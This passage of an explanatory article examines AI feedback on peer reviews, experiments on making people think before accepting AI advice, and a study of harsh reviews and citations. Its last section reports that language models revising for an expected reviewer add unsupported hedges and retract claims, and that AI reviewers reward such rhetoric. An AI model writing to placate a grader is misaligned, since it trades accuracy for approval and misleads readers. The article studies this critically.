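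The researchers randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. This made 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews eligible. About an hour after a reviewer submitted one of these, two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet each drafted comments on it. Further calls to the model merged the drafts, removed mistakes and nitpicks, and put the result in a standard format. The system posted the feedback only if it passed automatic quality tests. It posted feedback on 18,946 reviews. When an eligible review got none, it was usually because the system had found nothing to correct.

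Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the feedback, and the reviewer was free to ignore it. Of the reviewers who received it, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. The revised reviews grew by an average of 80 words. The researchers used Claude to compare the versions and estimated that reviewers adopted about 12,200 of the 69,800 suggestions.

Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. In the conference's summary, *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Zou and Thakkar write that the feedback improved quality "in 89% of the cases." That claim is too broad, because the researchers compared only reviews whose writers had used more than 60% of the suggestions. Most reviewers who received feedback changed nothing, and about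 24% used at least one suggestion. Even if 89% of that group's reviews improved, only about a fifth of the reviews that got feedback became better.

The two judges may also have reacted partly to length. Thakkar and colleagues cite research in which people who rated peer reviews were strongly biased by how long the reviews were. A more specific review also doesn't always mean the reviewer thought harder. In one published example, a reviewer complained that a paper applied its method only to classifying images. The system suggested two questions about other visual tasks, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word.

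In a more encouraging example, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, and the system pointed to a table with results for one version. The reviewer then asked about a newer version, which spared the authors a question the paper had already answered. Such corrections were rare because the system could point out a misunderstanding only if it was certain and could quote the passage that proved it. Most of its suggestions were for reviewers to be more specific. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether a model can talk reviewers out of wrong objections.

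Feedback had a small effect on the later discussion. Authors wrote longer rebuttals to reviewers who had been eligible for feedback, averaging 855 words instead of 807, and those reviewers wrote slightly longer replies. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, and clearer criticism may well be easier to answer in detail, but the longer rebuttals also meant more work for authors.

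The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one eligible review and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. This doesn't show whether the decisions improved, because a conference can accept the same share of papers and still choose better ones. Thakkar and colleagues also didn't compare the quality of the final papers. The trial shows that challenging reviewers can improve some of their reviews, but it doesn't show that the papers benefited.

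### Making people think first

Friction might also help by changing how people use advice. An author who accepts every objection will act on the false alarms too. Researchers have tried to prevent this kind of overreliance on AI with cognitive forcing functions, which make people stop and think before they accept a suggestion.

In an influential early experiment, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a substitute. A simulated AI gave suggestions and was wrong about a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. These three forcing designs produced similar results, so the table combines them. It shows how often people picked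 the right ingredient to remove. The middle column is a rough calculation from the other two.

| | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Immediate suggestion | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| Forced to think | 27% | 67% | 57% |

People who were forced to think caught more of the AI's mistakes, though they still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. The forcing designs made people more skeptical, but their results over all the meals were no better, which implies that they also rejected enough correct advice to roughly cancel the gain.

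Whether a forcing design improves accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong half the time, forcing would raise the share of meals they got right from about 40% to 47%. With an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, it would lower that share from about 69% to 65%. By analogy, an author has more to gain from thinking first when most of a reviewer's objections are false alarms.

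Buçinca and colleagues also found that the more people trusted a design and wanted to use it again, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. On average, people rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex, but they trusted and preferred them only slightly less, and those differences were not significant. People therefore did not necessarily reject the designs that helped them. Forcing may also help some people more than others. On the harder task of choosing both the right ingredient and the best substitute, only people who enjoy effortful thinking did significantly better with forcing when the AI was wrong.

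That experiment is more than five years old and used a simulated AI. A more recent one, *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026), used ChatGPT. It divided 130 participants into three groups and gave them two classic puzzles that tempt people into a wrong first answer. Those without AI got 33% of the answers right, those who could consult ChatGPT immediately got 49%, and those invited to answer first and then consult it got 67%.

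The third group scored only 38% on its first attempt, so it gained a lot from the AI. It also consulted ChatGPT about twice as often as the group with immediate access. Trying a puzzle first may have shown people that they needed help. But ChatGPT's answers were always correct in this experiment, so people could do well by simply accepting them. The experiment therefore shows that thinking first can help people use good advice, but not that it helps them resist bad advice.

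Results for writing are less clear. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people judged an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as a summary of a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan. A second had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed."

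People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed drafts significantly less often than people who answered the what-if question. But neither group differed significantly from people who only clicked "Proceed," so the experiment doesn't clearly show that either question was better than none. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, even though those who answered it accepted flawed drafts more often, so perceived helpfulness was again a poor guide to results.

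In a second analysis by Ghosh and colleagues, which accounts for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions question lowered accuracy compared with no question. But in the same analysis, people judged flawed drafts more accurately than sound ones, whereas the raw figures show the opposite. The direction of the results may have been reversed by mistake, in which case they would suggest that the assumptions question improved accuracy.

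These experiments offer some support for the idea behind Prober.ai's gate, which makes students defend their essay before they get advice. They also suggest an easier version for authors, who could write down how well they think a claim is supported before reading the objection to it. But no one in these experiments revised their own writing, so the effect on a finished paper is still a guess.

### Tougher reviews and more citations

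Some journals release their referees' reports, which seem to offer an easier way to study whether friction improves the finished work. *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the complete review correspondence for 8,000 papers that *Nature Communications* published from 2017 to 2024. A language model split the reports into separate criticisms and matched each with the authors' reply. It then scored each criticism from 1 to 10 on its severity, constructiveness and intellectual value, and on how much work the authors did in response.

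Papers that received more severe and more valuable criticism were cited more in the three years after publication, as were papers that needed more revision. How constructive the criticism was made almost no difference. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for the size and seniority of the author team, the number of referees and rounds, and the year. The amount of revision had the strongest link with citations.

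Every paper in the sample had been accepted, and that alone could produce the pattern, even if tough referees don't make papers better. As an invented example, suppose a journal receives 1,000 important papers, which would each get 30 citations, and 1,000 ordinary ones, which would each get 10. Half of each kind get harsh referees by chance, and the reviews don't change the papers. After a harsh review, important papers are often accepted, but ordinary ones rarely are.

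| Referees | Important papers accepted, out of 500 | Ordinary papers accepted, out of 500 | Average citations per accepted paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 400 | 200 | 23 |
| Harsh | 300 | 25 | 28 |

The accepted papers with harsh referees have more citations because those referees rejected most of the ordinary papers they reviewed. The harshness didn't improve any of the accepted papers. Across all 2,000 submissions, there is no connection between harshness and a paper's importance.

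Referees may also be responding to a paper's importance. A paper that claims to overturn a theory invites harder questions than one that adds a data point, and other scientists are more likely to cite it whatever the referees write. This fits the finding that severe criticism of a paper's novelty and concepts had the strongest link with citations. Field could matter too, because the researchers found that the severity of criticism and the amount of revision vary between fields, as do citation rates, but they don't list field among the differences they allowed for. Citations measure attention, and an unsound paper can attract a lot of it.

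Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show whether stricter review causes higher impact. Their results do show that severe reports are common among papers that later do well, which is useful to an author who has just received one. But the results give no reason to make a reviewer harsher. To find out whether stricter review raises impact, a journal would have to assign tougher or milder reviews at random and follow every submission, including the rejected ones.

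### Writing to satisfy the reviewer

Objections can make work harder to object to without making it better. An author with access to an AI reviewer can revise the work and rerun the reviewer until it returns no more objections, and an author who uses AI to revise can go through many rounds in an hour.

In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how models change a text when they expect criticism. They asked models to rewrite 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. One request was only to polish the paragraph. Another was to revise it for a leading conference and address a reviewer's likely concerns. The researchers call a change "defensive" if it narrows or questions the original claims without support in the material the model was given.

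When the models only polished the text, they added no more unsupported qualifications than the authors had used. When they had to address a reviewer's likely concerns, all the models tested added some. GPT-6-astra added the most and also began to retract the authors' claims. Asking the models to maximize the paper's chance of acceptance had much less effect, so they seem to have been reacting to expected criticism rather than to the stakes. Asking for scientific accuracy without mentioning reviewers also produced many qualifications.

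Two AI reviewers, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then scored both kinds of rewrite. Four doctoral students in computer science read 20 of the paragraphs, and each student saw only one version of any paragraph. The table shows how the ratings of GPT-6-astra's rewrites changed when the model addressed a reviewer's concerns instead of only polishing.

| Who rated the text | What they rated | Change |
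|---|---|---|
| AI reviewers | Overall quality (1–10) | +1.22 |
| AI reviewers | Soundness (1–10) | +1.84 |
| Human readers | Ease of reading (1–7) | −0.70 |
| Human readers | Effort needed (1–7) | +1.05 |
| Human readers | How certain the authors seem (1–5) | −0.97 |

The two versions differed in more than their qualifications, so Liao and colleagues had another model, Grok 4.7, delete only the qualifications from four models' rewrites. The AI reviewers' overall scores fell by an average of 0.82 points. Some of this drop may reflect lost content, since scores fell further when Grok deleted more words, but the reviewers also seem to have rewarded the qualifications themselves. They complained of too much caution more often in GPT-6-astra's defensive versions than in the polished ones, yet the defensive versions scored higher even in reviews that made this complaint.

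This is an improvement if the authors had claimed too much, and some had. Two doctoral students compared some of the changes with the full papers and agreed that GPT-6-astra had retracted 18 claims. Both judged 13 of these retractions justified and only one unnecessary, and they didn't agree that any of the 18 claims was well supported. The expected criticism made the text more accurate where claims had gone beyond the evidence.

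The added qualifications were much less useful. Of 60 that the students checked, both judged 36 redundant, 16 justified and three wrong. The redundant ones were true but added nothing for a careful reader, often because the authors had already limited the claim. The human readers answered every comprehension question correctly with either version, so the defensive style took more effort to read but didn't reduce basic understanding. With only four readers, the extra effort is uncertain. AI reviewers that saw a single paragraph may also have had good reason to prefer claims that the paragraph itself could support.

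If a reviewer objects that the supplement study had no comparison group, the author can run a new trial or withdraw the claim that the supplement improves sleep. Withdrawing the claim makes the paper weaker but more accurate. If the reviewer wrongly objects to the percentage, the author could write that "about 75% slept better, although this figure should be interpreted with caution." That might satisfy the reviewer, but the figure was exact, so the added hedges make the sentence worse.

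Liao and colleagues also tested repeated revision. In each of three rounds, a model listed a paragraph's weaknesses as a peer reviewer would, then revised the paragraph to address them. After one round, three GPT models had retracted 11 to 25% of the authors' claims, while Claude Opus 5.5 had retracted 1.2%. By the third round, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length and contained more unsupported qualifications than after the first. When the models only polished the paragraphs for three rounds, neither the unsupported qualifications nor the retractions increased noticeably.

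The models could not run new experiments or add results, so they could answer an objection only by changing the words. A human author has other options, such as doing the missing analysis, but an author with a deadline is often in much the same position as the models.

Revising until the reviewer stops objecting is a poor rule, even for an author who never writes defensively, because a reviewer with a modest false-alarm rate rarely gives a clean review. Suppose a draft makes 40 claims, all of them sound, and the reviewer flags each one 5% of the time, independently in every round. The chance of a clean review in any round is $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%. The author would need about eight rounds on average to get one, and would deal with about 16 false alarms. If the author added a caveat for each, a draft that needed no changes would gain about 16 caveats. Real reviewers are likely to repeat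 the same mistaken objection, in which case the author could get a clean review only by changing a sound claim.

A rising score is also a poor signal to stop revising, because Li and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores can change with a paper's rhetoric even when its scientific content stays the same.

An author can guard against this by looking at how each objection was resolved. A corrected number, a new analysis or the withdrawal of an unsupported claim is an improvement that someone else can check. A new caveat needs a reason in the evidence, and Liao and colleagues advise authors to check GPT's qualifications against their own results. They also warn against deleting caveats to make a paper look stronger, because some of those the models added were needed. A colleague who hasn't seen the objections is probably a better judge of the wording than the same reviewer in another round.
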